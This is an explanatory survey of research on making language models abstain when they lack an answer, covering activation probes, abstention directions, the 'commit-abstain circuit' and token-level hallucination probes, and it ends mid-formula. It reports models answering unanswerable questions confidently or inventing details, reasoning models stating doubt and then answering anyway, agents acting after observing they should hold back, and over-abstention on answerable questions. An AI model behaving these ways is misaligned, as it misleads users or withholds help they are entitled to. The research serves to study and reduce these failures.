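# Making language models abstain by acting on their internal signals of not knowing

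## How a model can register that it does not know and still answer

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that procedure makes it stop when it has no good answer. Abstention means declining to answer because knowledge or information is missing. The model may say "I don't know", ask for the missing detail, or point out that the question rests on a mistake. Declining a harmful request is a different behaviour, called safety refusal. Models abstain less often than they should, and one line of research tries to correct this with signals from inside the model.

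Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave Ministral 3B, a small open model, a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. They then asked it, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The passage does not answer this question, and the right response is to say so. The model instead wrote "Labour's key figures did not return", with no hedge.

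The researchers had identified the components of the network that matter most to the choice between answering and abstaining. Just before the model's first word, the combined contributions of those components clearly favored abstention. The rest of the network outweighed them, and the top token for starting an answer scored slightly higher than the top token for starting an abstention. A small classifier that read the same components estimated a 0.17 probability that the question was answerable.

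So the model's internal state contains information about whether it can answer, but its choice to answer need not follow that information. Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gap between those two token scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The gap still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. They attribute this to the parts of the network that favour abstaining, which act too late and too weakly. Saying that a model "registers" its ignorance means only that a classifier can detect a difference in the model's internal state, not that the model is aware of it.

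### Why a question may have no answer

Sometimes the question leaves out information needed to answer it. "When is the last time we missed the NCAA tournament?" has no answer until the user names a team. Sometimes the supplied text leaves out the needed information, as in the Scottish case. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. For example, no one has yet chosen the host of the 2050 Olympics. And sometimes the answer exists but the model never learned it.

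*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that much later work builds on, sorts unanswerable questions into six scenarios. Three match reasons given above: an underspecified question, an underspecified context and an unknown answer. The other three are false premises, questions of personal viewpoint, and stale questions, whose answers may have changed since training. One false-premise item is about the year George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. OLMo 7B, an open model, replied that he began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

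Testing a model on facts it never learned is difficult because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. Researchers often ask instead about things that do not exist, such as the author of an invented novel. *PhantomBench* (2026) offers evidence that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. This boundary differs between models, whereas an unsolved research problem is unsolved for all of them.

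All of this differs from a wrong answer to an answerable question, such as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Many benchmarks don't make this distinction clear. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two labels, answerable and unanswerable. A question with a known answer therefore counts as answerable even when it lies far outside what the model knows.

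### Reading the signal

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activations or hidden state. Every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, this vector has 2,560 entries.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, here whether a question is answerable, from the model's activations. Researchers run the model on questions with known labels, store the activations (often those at the last token of the question) and fit the classifier to them without changing the model. They usually measure the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher "unanswerable" score than a randomly chosen answerable one.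 An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The simplest way to get such a score needs only averages. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the standard recipe. Let $\mathbf{x}(q)$ be the activation vector at the last token of question $q$ in some chosen layer, $U$ a set of unanswerable questions and $A$ a set of answerable ones. Then

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{q\in U}\mathbf{x}(q)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{q\in A}\mathbf{x}(q),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}=\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.$$

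The unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is $\mathbf{r}$ divided by its length, points from the average answerable question toward the average unanswerable one. The score of a new question $q$ is the dot product $\mathbf{x}(q)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which measures how far the question lies in that direction.

Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 2,560, and let the activations average $(3,1)$ for unanswerable questions and $(1,1)$ for answerable ones. The difference is $(2,0)$, its length is 2, and the unit direction is $(1,0)$, so the score is just the first entry. The midpoint of the two averages, $(2,1)$, scores 2, which is a convenient default threshold. A real system would choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake. A new question with activations $(2.4,\,0.5)$ scores 2.4, which is above the threshold, so it is classified as unanswerable.

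The direction $\mathbf{r}$ also captures any other difference between the two sets of questions. If the unanswerable questions are philosophical and the answerable ones are trivia, $\mathbf{r}$ will partly measure whether a question is philosophical. Itai and colleagues therefore built matched pairs that share a template and differ in one slot, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*.

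*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorts questions into answerable ones that the model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. On SelfAware, a common test set, probes on the activations of five models separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The same kind of classifier, given only the model's confidence in its own answer, scored 0.54 to 0.67. But a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, so much of the probes' success was possible without looking inside any model. On real user questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false presuppositions, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.73, though this was still better than using the words alone (0.59) or answer confidence (0.58 at best).

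Wagner also found that the answerability score hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale, questions answered correctly averaged 0.90, questions answered wrongly 0.86, and unanswerable questions −0.90. Answer confidence did roughly the reverse, separating correct answers from the other two groups but not those groups from each other. A system that relies on the answerability score alone will therefore let through most wrong answers to answerable questions. Checking confidence would not catch all of these, since some are confident errors, wrong answers that the model gives with high probability or repeats when sampled again. The activations do carry some information about correctness, and more of it in Wagner's larger models, but extracting it requires a probe trained for that purpose.

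### Three ways to act on it

A gate is a rule outside the model that replaces its answer with an abstention when a score crosses a threshold, without changing anything inside the model. For the earlier question at $(2.4,\,0.5)$, the score of 2.4 exceeds the threshold of 2, so the user sees "I don't know", whatever the model would have written.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

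$$\mathbf{x}'(q)=\mathbf{x}(q)+m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

With $m=2$ the question moves to $(4.4,\,0.5)$. Steering changes only the input to the later layers, so the model may now abstain or may still answer. In its plain form, steering also moves every question by the same amount, so an easy answerable question at $(1.2,\,0.8)$ would move to $(3.2,\,0.8)$, beyond the average unanswerable question.

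Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples. Here the examples give the answer to questions the model can answer and "I don't know" to questions it cannot. Training alters the weights, the stored numbers from which the model computes everything else, so it changes how the model decides whether to answer. The retrained model then works without a rule or added vector. But the two-entry picture may no longer hold, because the same question can have a different position in the retrained model, and a direction computed before training may no longer work.

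### Counting the mistakes

Any of these systems can fail in two ways. A false abstention, also called over-abstention or over-refusal, withholds an answer to a question the model could have answered. A missed abstention is an answer where the model should have abstained. For example, a system that abstains on 12 of 60 answerable questions and 30 of 40 unanswerable ones makes 12 false abstentions and 10 missed abstentions.

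| | System answers | System abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 48 | 12 (false abstentions) | 60 |
| Unanswerable | 10 (missed abstentions) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers, is 58%. Coverage of answerable questions is 48 out of 60, or 80%, so the false-abstention rate is 20%. The missed-abstention rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Many papers report its complement, abstention recall, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were right, is 30 out of 42, or 71%.

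A perfect system would answer only 60 of these questions, so low overall coverage is not a fault in itself. The table does not show how many of the 48 answers are correct. It can also make a cautious system look worse than it is. If the model would have got 5 of the 12 withheld questions wrong, the user lost nothing when it withheld those 5, yet a benchmark with two labels counts all 12 as false abstentions.

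*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines recall differently, including wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator. If 8 of the 48 answers were wrong, the system that scores 75% on the definition above would score 30 out of 48, or 62.5%, on this one.

### How often current models fail to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Average abstention recall, the share of warranted abstentions that a model made, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. False abstentions were rare on most datasets. Model size barely helped. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion.

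Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention recall. Qwen2.5 32B had the best recall, 0.71, while s1.1 32B, a reasoning model made from it, had 0.43. Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap between more recent reasoning models and their ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

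The best evidence on the newest systems is narrower. Wilcox and colleagues turned findings from Arctic research papers into 194 multiple-choice questions, each with an explicit option to abstain. They asked every question in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with that answer replaced by another wrong one. When the right answer was missing, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 2.1% of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 10.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 on 46.9% and ChatGPT Astra on 74.1%. But Astra also abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the right answer was there. Across eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only about 5 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

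The reported rates imply that, on questions that had a right option, Astra was correct roughly nine times in ten when it answered, and Sol nearly six times in ten. But Astra answered so seldom that it got only about a third of these questions right, while Sol got more than half. In some of the cases counted as false abstentions, Astra may well not have known the answer, since the findings are obscure. The test is small, no Arctic scientist checked the items, and recognizing that none of the listed options is right is not quite the same skill as admitting ignorance in free text.

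Measured abstention rates also depend on what counts as an abstention. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which covers 14 model families, 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without document search were premise denials, in which the model rejected the question's premise instead of admitting that it did not know. Nine of the 14 families did this more often than they abstained. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test with images and text, reports that an extreme instruction to abstain raised abstention from 1% to 41%, and interprets this as evidence that models suppress uncertainty signals they already have. That is plausible, but an instruction can also make a model abstain more on all questions, so the rise alone does not show that the model was suppressing such signals.

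When a model that uses software tools fails to abstain, it takes an action it should not have taken. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks where the agent should have held back after inspecting the situation. Success rates ranged from 48.5% for Kimi K2.5 to 79.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. The most common failure for every model was to make the relevant observation and then act anyway, which happened in 17.5% to 34.0% of runs.

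## The case for a gate that decides before the model answers

A model that answers an unanswerable question often already has information in its activations that the question is unanswerable, but the computation that picks its first word uses that information badly. Nguyen and colleagues call this "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". If they are right, the model doesn't need to learn anything new, and a probe and a gate can decide whether it should answer before it writes a word.

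### The evidence from 2023

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, made the first half of this argument with three open models of 11 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage and a question that the passage might not answer, using three reading comprehension datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has hand-written questions about a single paragraph, Natural Questions has real Google searches, and MuSiQue has questions that need facts from several paragraphs. To make questions in the last two unanswerable, the researchers replaced a paragraph that held needed information with a similar one.

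They scored abstention with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The models seldom abstained when given only the passage and the question. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, had an F1 of 46 out of 100 on SQuAD, 14 on Natural Questions and 7 on MuSiQue. Those scores rose to 92, 84 and 67 when the prompt included the reply to give if the passage held no answer. But this hint also lowered the F1 of the answers to answerable questions, by 8.3% on average across the models.

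The researchers then looked for the same information without the hint. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate replies in parallel and returns the likeliest, and often found a reply among the runners-up acknowledging that the question had no answer. They also trained a probe for each model and dataset on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's activations at the first generated token. Every one of these probes reached an F1 above 75 on the plain prompt, and those for Flan-UL2 scored 90, 87 and 78. Probes on the first layer, which represents the tokens before the model has related them to each other, scored between 15 and 48. The hint greatly changed the replies, but in most cases it barely changed what a probe could find. This is good evidence that the hint mainly changed how the models used the information.

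A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check whether Flan-UL2 used information about answerability, Slobodkin and colleagues altered its activations as little as possible while removing everything that a linear classifier could use to predict answerability. The model's F1 on SQuAD fell from 50 to 31, so it had been using some of that information. The removal also worsened its responses to answerable questions, where exact matches fell from 87% to 82%.

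### A direction chosen by its effect on abstention

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, turned the idea into a simpler gate. They worked with two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Chat models wrap each question in a fixed template, whose last few tokens come after the question and before the reply. The researchers used the standard method, a difference between two averages, at every layer and each of these token positions, which gave them a large set of candidate directions.

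The obvious next step would be to keep whichever candidate best separated the two kinds of question. Lavi and colleagues instead kept the one that had the largest effect on the model's behaviour. Their prompt instructed the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer, and both models split that word so that its first token is "un". They added each candidate in turn to the activations for a set of validation questions and measured the probability of "un" as the next token. If $p_i$ is that probability for question $i$ of $K$, the candidate's steering score is

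$$\psi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A question with $p_i=0.5$ contributes 0 to the sum, and one with $p_i=0.9$ contributes about 2.2. The method selects the candidate with the highest average. This should exclude directions that reflect some difference between the two sets, such as topic, and don't affect whether the model abstains. The selected direction came from near the middle of the network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

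The gate then uses only the activations along this direction, measured by the dot-product score described earlier. To set the threshold, Lavi and colleagues looked at the share of unanswerable questions each possible threshold would flag and the share of answerable ones it would wrongly flag. They chose the threshold closest to the ideal of 100% and 0%. For example, they would prefer a threshold that flags 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, which is 0.28 from the ideal, to one that flags 90% and 40%, which is 0.41 from it.

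They tested the gate on the three datasets above and on RepLiQA, whose passages were new and not on the web, so a model could not answer from memory. Each test had 2,000 questions, half of them answerable. The error rates below are calculated from the recall they report when the direction and threshold came from the dataset being tested.

| | Llama 3 8B: false abstentions | Llama 3 8B: missed abstentions | Gemma 3 12B: false abstentions | Gemma 3 12B: missed abstentions |
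|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| RepLiQA | 3.3% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Natural Questions | 22.7% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 16.6% |
| MuSiQue | 23.5% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 28.1% |

The single direction had an average F1 of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma across answerable and unanswerable questions and the four datasets. A logistic-regression probe did somewhat better, with 86.5 and 87.8. Using the prompt alone and letting the model decide did worse than either. The argument for the single direction is that it transferred better to datasets it was not derived from, though it usually needed a new threshold there.

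Some of the errors in the table come from wrong labels in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions by hand. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and found that another 26 questions had the wrong label. For example, "Where is the ileum located in the body?" is labeled unanswerable in Natural Questions, although the passage describes the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine. The researchers did not check the questions where the gate agreed with the label, and wrong labels among those would make the gate look better than it is.

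Adding the same direction to the activations was far less selective than measuring where each question already lay along it. At the strongest setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. So adding the direction strongly affects abstention, but measuring is the better way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### Measuring the model's own decision

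These studies show that the information exists and that the model uses it to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out why it has so little effect. They measured the decision just before the first word, when the model has given every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. They collected 17 tokens that reliably begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. With $c^*$ the highest-scoring answering token and $a^*$ the highest-scoring abstaining token for an input $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

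$$\Delta(x)=z_{c^*}(x)-z_{a^*}(x),$$

where $z$ is the logit. A positive margin favours answering. In the Scottish election case the margin was about 1.4, which made the top answering token about four times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer and changed course partway.

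The researchers tested ten models on SQuAD, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of open questions that includes ones about unsolved problems and future events. The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The model computes the margin from the residual stream, so the residual stream must contain at least as much information about answerability as the margin does. The margin favoured answering on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, but the rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

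The datasets differed even more. On MuSiQue, the margin favoured answering on only about 10% of the unanswerable questions, but it favoured abstaining on about 42% of the answerable ones. The models' own decisions therefore lead to both unjustified answers and unjustified abstentions, though the paper emphasises only the unjustified answers.

The margin has a convenient property. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. All of them add their outputs to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum, and the margin splits into one contribution per component:

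$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_{k}v_k(x),\qquad v_k(x)=\mathbf{d}(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}_k(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_k(x)$ is the output of component $k$, and $\mathbf{d}(x)$ is the difference between the two vectors that the model uses to score $c^*$ and $a^*$. The remainder $\kappa(x)$ comes from the input embedding and any constant terms. The sum is exact only if we hold the final rescaling of the residual stream fixed, as is usual in this kind of analysis. Component $k$ pushes the model toward answering if $v_k$ is positive and toward abstaining if it is negative.

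For example, a KUQ question asked Llama 3.2 3B whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model said yes, with a margin of 7.94. One MLP sublayer, in layer 19, contributed 8.27. Without it, the contributions of the components that Nguyen and colleagues consider important would have summed to −3.74, in favour of abstaining. KUQ labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, though many readers would find "yes" a reasonable reply.

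### Finding the circuit

To decide which components matter, the researchers attached a gate to each of 72 to 87 preselected candidates per model. These gates differ from the rule that withholds an answer. Each is a number $G_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output, so 0 switches the component off and 1 leaves it alone. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the gates to minimise

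$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}(2y-1)\,\Delta(x\mid G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_k g_k .$$

The first sum runs over a batch of $B$ questions, with $y=1$ for answerable questions and $y=0$ for unanswerable ones. Minimising it raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. In the second sum, $g_k$ is an adjustable number that controls gate $G_k$. It is limited to a fixed range, and larger values open the gate.

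The procedure has three phases. In the first, $\lambda$ is zero, and the optimiser finds gates that separate the two kinds of question. The other two phases start from that result, one with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate to open, and one with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate to close. If a component makes no difference to the separation, its gate opens in one phase and closes in the other. Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open when pushed to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed when pushed to open. They repeated the procedure from ten random starts and kept components that got the same label in at least eight.

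The components that remain form the "commit-abstain circuit". It makes up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of those are MLP sublayers. The circuit's contributions alone give the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are easy to misread because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases but counts as abstention-promoting, because closing its gate improves the separation between the two kinds of question. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even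 though a useful detector of unanswerable questions would behave this way.

That may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components unexpectedly made the models answer more often. On average, 31.7% of all decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17, so these components carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Removing the abstention-promoting components barely changed the AUROC, but it flipped 17.1% of decisions toward answering and 7.8% toward abstaining. In four of the ten models, flips toward abstaining were more common.

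### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues' central finding is that, on unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the network's depth, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. They then turned sharply toward abstaining when the model abstained, but when it wrongly answered, they kept building toward answering until about 90% and only then began to fall, too late to reverse the decision. Consistent with this order, components labelled commitment-promoting outnumbered those labelled abstention-promoting in the first 60% of every model's layers, by at least 1.4 to 1.

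The signed contributions are the better evidence because they do not depend on the ambiguous labels. But they measure only a component's direct effect on the final scores. An early component may matter mostly through how later components use its output, and the sum attributes that influence to the later components.

To test whether the corrections are also too weak, the researchers multiplied the outputs of circuit components by a factor $\alpha$. At moderate strengths, up to $\alpha=3$, the components that promote commitment and those that promote abstention had opposite effects of similar size. Amplifying the former lowered the false-abstention rate from 0.320 to 0.210 but raised the missed-abstention rate from 0.296 to 0.418. Amplifying the latter lowered the missed-abstention rate to 0.197 but raised the false-abstention rate to 0.415.

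The symmetry disappeared at extreme strengths. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 almost eliminated false abstentions, but missed abstentions remained common when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by 1,000, at nearly the same rate as when they were multiplied by 100.

The levelling-off follows from how these models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The operation, called RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned vector $\gamma$. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the rest of the residual stream and $\mathbf{h}$ the amplified component's output, then for large $\alpha$

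$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{R}+\alpha\mathbf{h})=\frac{\mathbf{R}+\alpha\mathbf{h}}{\text{RMS}(\mathbf{R}+\alpha\mathbf{h})}\cdot\gamma\;\approx\;\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\text{RMS}(\mathbf{h})}\cdot\gamma .$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels and $\mathbf{R}$ becomes too small to matter, so the next layer receives essentially the direction of $\mathbf{h}$ and nothing else the model has computed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a commitment-promoting direction can produce an answer by itself, but an abstention-promoting direction cannot produce an abstention alone.

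The scoring could also explain this result. It counts only 17 tokens as abstaining and every other token as answering, so if such an extreme edit makes a model produce nonsense, the model will nearly always be scored as answering. That would remove false abstentions but leave the missed-abstention rate unchanged. In seven of the ten models, that rate at $\alpha=100$ was indeed within 0.01 of its original value. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the corrections come late than the claim that they are intrinsically weak.

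### A classifier that reads the circuit

The practical test does not depend on that interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a question was answerable. Its inputs were the contributions of the circuit's 16 to 64 components on that question, plus a few summary statistics such as their mean and range. The system abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold set on validation data. Finding a circuit took 8 to 78 minutes per model on a single GPU. The gate does not require sampling several answers.

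Across ten models and three datasets, the classifier made the right decision on an average of 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% when the decision was based on the sign of the model's own margin. The rate of false abstentions fell from 0.320 to 0.127. Half of the test questions were answerable, so the rate of missed abstentions can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. The results behind these averages vary widely.

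| | False abstentions: own margin | False abstentions: classifier | Missed abstentions: own margin | Missed abstentions: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 47% | 19% | 12% | 26% |
| Mean | 32% | 13% | 30% | 24% |

On KUQ the classifier greatly reduces both missed and false abstentions. On SQuAD it hardly reduces missed abstentions, and on MuSiQue it more than doubles them while making far fewer false ones. Most of the overall gain therefore comes from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined to answer. That is useful, but the study begins with a different problem, which is confident answers to unanswerable questions.

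Part of the gain in accuracy may come from a better threshold. The comparison uses a cutoff of zero for the model's own margin, which suits some models badly. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B's margin had an AUROC of 0.875, but the zero cutoff led to the right decision on only about 60% of the test questions because the model abstained far too often. Moving the cutoff would have fixed some of this without using a circuit. AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, and the classifier's was still 8.2 points higher than the margin's (0.864 versus 0.782), though this advantage is smaller than the gain in accuracy.

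The success on KUQ also calls for some caution, because the wording of the questions may explain part of it. The unanswerable ones are about the unknown future and unsolved problems, and people tend to phrase such questions in recognisable ways. The word-only classifier in Wagner's experiments did well on the similar SelfAware questions. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier did much better than one trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit, but they did not compare it with a word-only classifier.

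### How it compares with other methods

The strongest rival method was HaMI, a neural network that reads the full activations of selected tokens in the model's response. The circuit classifier beat it on AUROC in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, and on accuracy in 20. The classifier also uses far fewer numbers per question and runs before the model responds. Even plain logistic regression on the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 points over the margin, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the contributions separate instead of adding them up.

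Nguyen and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and some were built for other purposes. They converted MERA, a method for steering activations, into a gate for the comparison. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree, had an average AUROC of only 0.53. But it estimates uncertainty about an answer, which Wagner found to be largely separate from whether the question has an answer, so its poor score here is little evidence of how well it catches wrong answers.

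The circuit study did not compare its classifier with Lavi and colleagues' direction, the closest alternative, but both teams tested Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD and MuSiQue. On SQuAD, the direction classified 84% of questions correctly and the circuit classifier 79%. On MuSiQue, the figures were 76% and 80%. The two studies used different samples and amounts of training data, so these figures aren't enough to rank the methods, but they give no reason to think that finding a circuit is clearly better than averaging activations.

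Nguyen and colleagues also tested the trained classifier, without further training, on two new datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware. HotpotQA questions require several passages, and the unanswerable versions replace the supporting passages with distracting ones. They added two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which they located new circuits and trained new classifiers on the original three datasets. The classifier beat the model's own margin in all 24 combinations, by 6.9 points on average, and beat HaMI in 19. Average accuracy rose from about 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from about 67% to 76% on SelfAware. The new datasets differ only modestly from the training data, since HotpotQA resembles MuSiQue and SelfAware resembles KUQ.

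### The cheaper alternative and the answers a gate lets through

It makes sense to try asking the model to abstain before building a gate, because a prompt sometimes works better. In Slobodkin and colleagues' results for Flan-UL2, a hint in the prompt scored 92 on SQuAD, while the probe scored 90. The probe led by 3 points on Natural Questions and by 11 on MuSiQue. Lavi and colleagues found that their gate outperformed a prompt, but *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports the opposite for questions that omit needed information. On those questions, a probe gate beat the unmodified model by 0.15 to 0.21 in all four models tested but trailed a one-line instruction to abstain by 0.05 to 0.09.

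The same study used the gate to decide when the model should ask the user for a missing detail. This scored 0.14 to 0.28 higher than asking equally often at random times, but it improved significantly on the unmodified model in only two of the four cases. One reason is that premature answers did little harm, because the model revised them once the user supplied the missing detail. Even a gate that correctly detects missing information may add little when the model would correct its mistake later in the conversation.

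A larger limitation of all three gates is that their labels mark only whether a question has an answer, and their evaluations measure only whether the system tried to give one. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study, and Slobodkin and colleagues' abstention score ignores whether an answer is correct. Wagner's results suggest that such a gate will let through most wrong answers to answerable questions.

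## Gates that act while the model is writing or reasoning

A gate that acts before the first word can use only the question, but many errors have little to do with it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model, describing a legal matter, made up the detail that an event took place "at his residence in San Diego".

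Some researchers therefore run the gate during the response, so that it can check each name, date or step as the model produces it. They also do this because a long response can mix accurate and invented details. *HalluEntity* (2025), a dataset that marks the false details in long responses, criticizes methods that score whole sentences or paragraphs because such a score doesn't show which part is wrong.

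### Labelling names and dates

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag false entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations). An entity has a definite first and last token, so a probe can flag it as soon as it appears. A system that checks whole claims must wait for the end of the sentence.

To collect examples of true and false entities for the probes, the researchers gave five open models thousands of prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. They told the models to include as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, an instruction that produces more errors than ordinary use would. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each response and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as false, so any true but obscure fact that the search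 failed to confirm became a false example.

They measured the errors in these labels in two ways. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out for checking, so the errors it missed were all in details it never checked.

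The test labels came from the same process, so the probes' scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, including the wrong ones. The probes scored slightly higher against labels from a second model, Claude Opus 4, on 224 responses. This is mildly reassuring, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

### A score for every token

The basic probe is a logistic regression on the activations, applied to each token as the model writes it. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$, taken about 95% of the way through the layers, then the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity is

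$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. The model computes $\mathbf{h}_i$ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

Training is less simple because the labels cover whole entities while the error may lie in one token. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, nothing is wrong with "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

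$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=(1-\omega)\sum_{i}w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The first sum runs over all tokens. The label $y_i$ is 1 for tokens in a false entity and 0 for all others, and the weight $w_i$ is 10 inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum runs over labelled entities $s$ and uses only the highest score in each.

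Suppose three tokens of a false entity score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-by-token penalty, before weighting, is 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02, mostly because the probe didn't flag harmless words. The second penalty is only 0.11 because one token scored high. If the entity were true, the second penalty would be 2.30, because that high score would be a false alarm. Training starts with $\omega=0$, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and gradually moves to $\omega=1$.

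The weights also limit the damage from errors that Claude missed, because those tokens count as true during training but carry a tenth of the weight of a labelled entity.

Obeso and colleagues also tried adding LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the model's layers, so that training could improve the activations as well as the probe. The adapters also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the probe's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A judge model preferred the altered model's responses to the original's only 36% of the time.

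The remedy was a second term in the training objective,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

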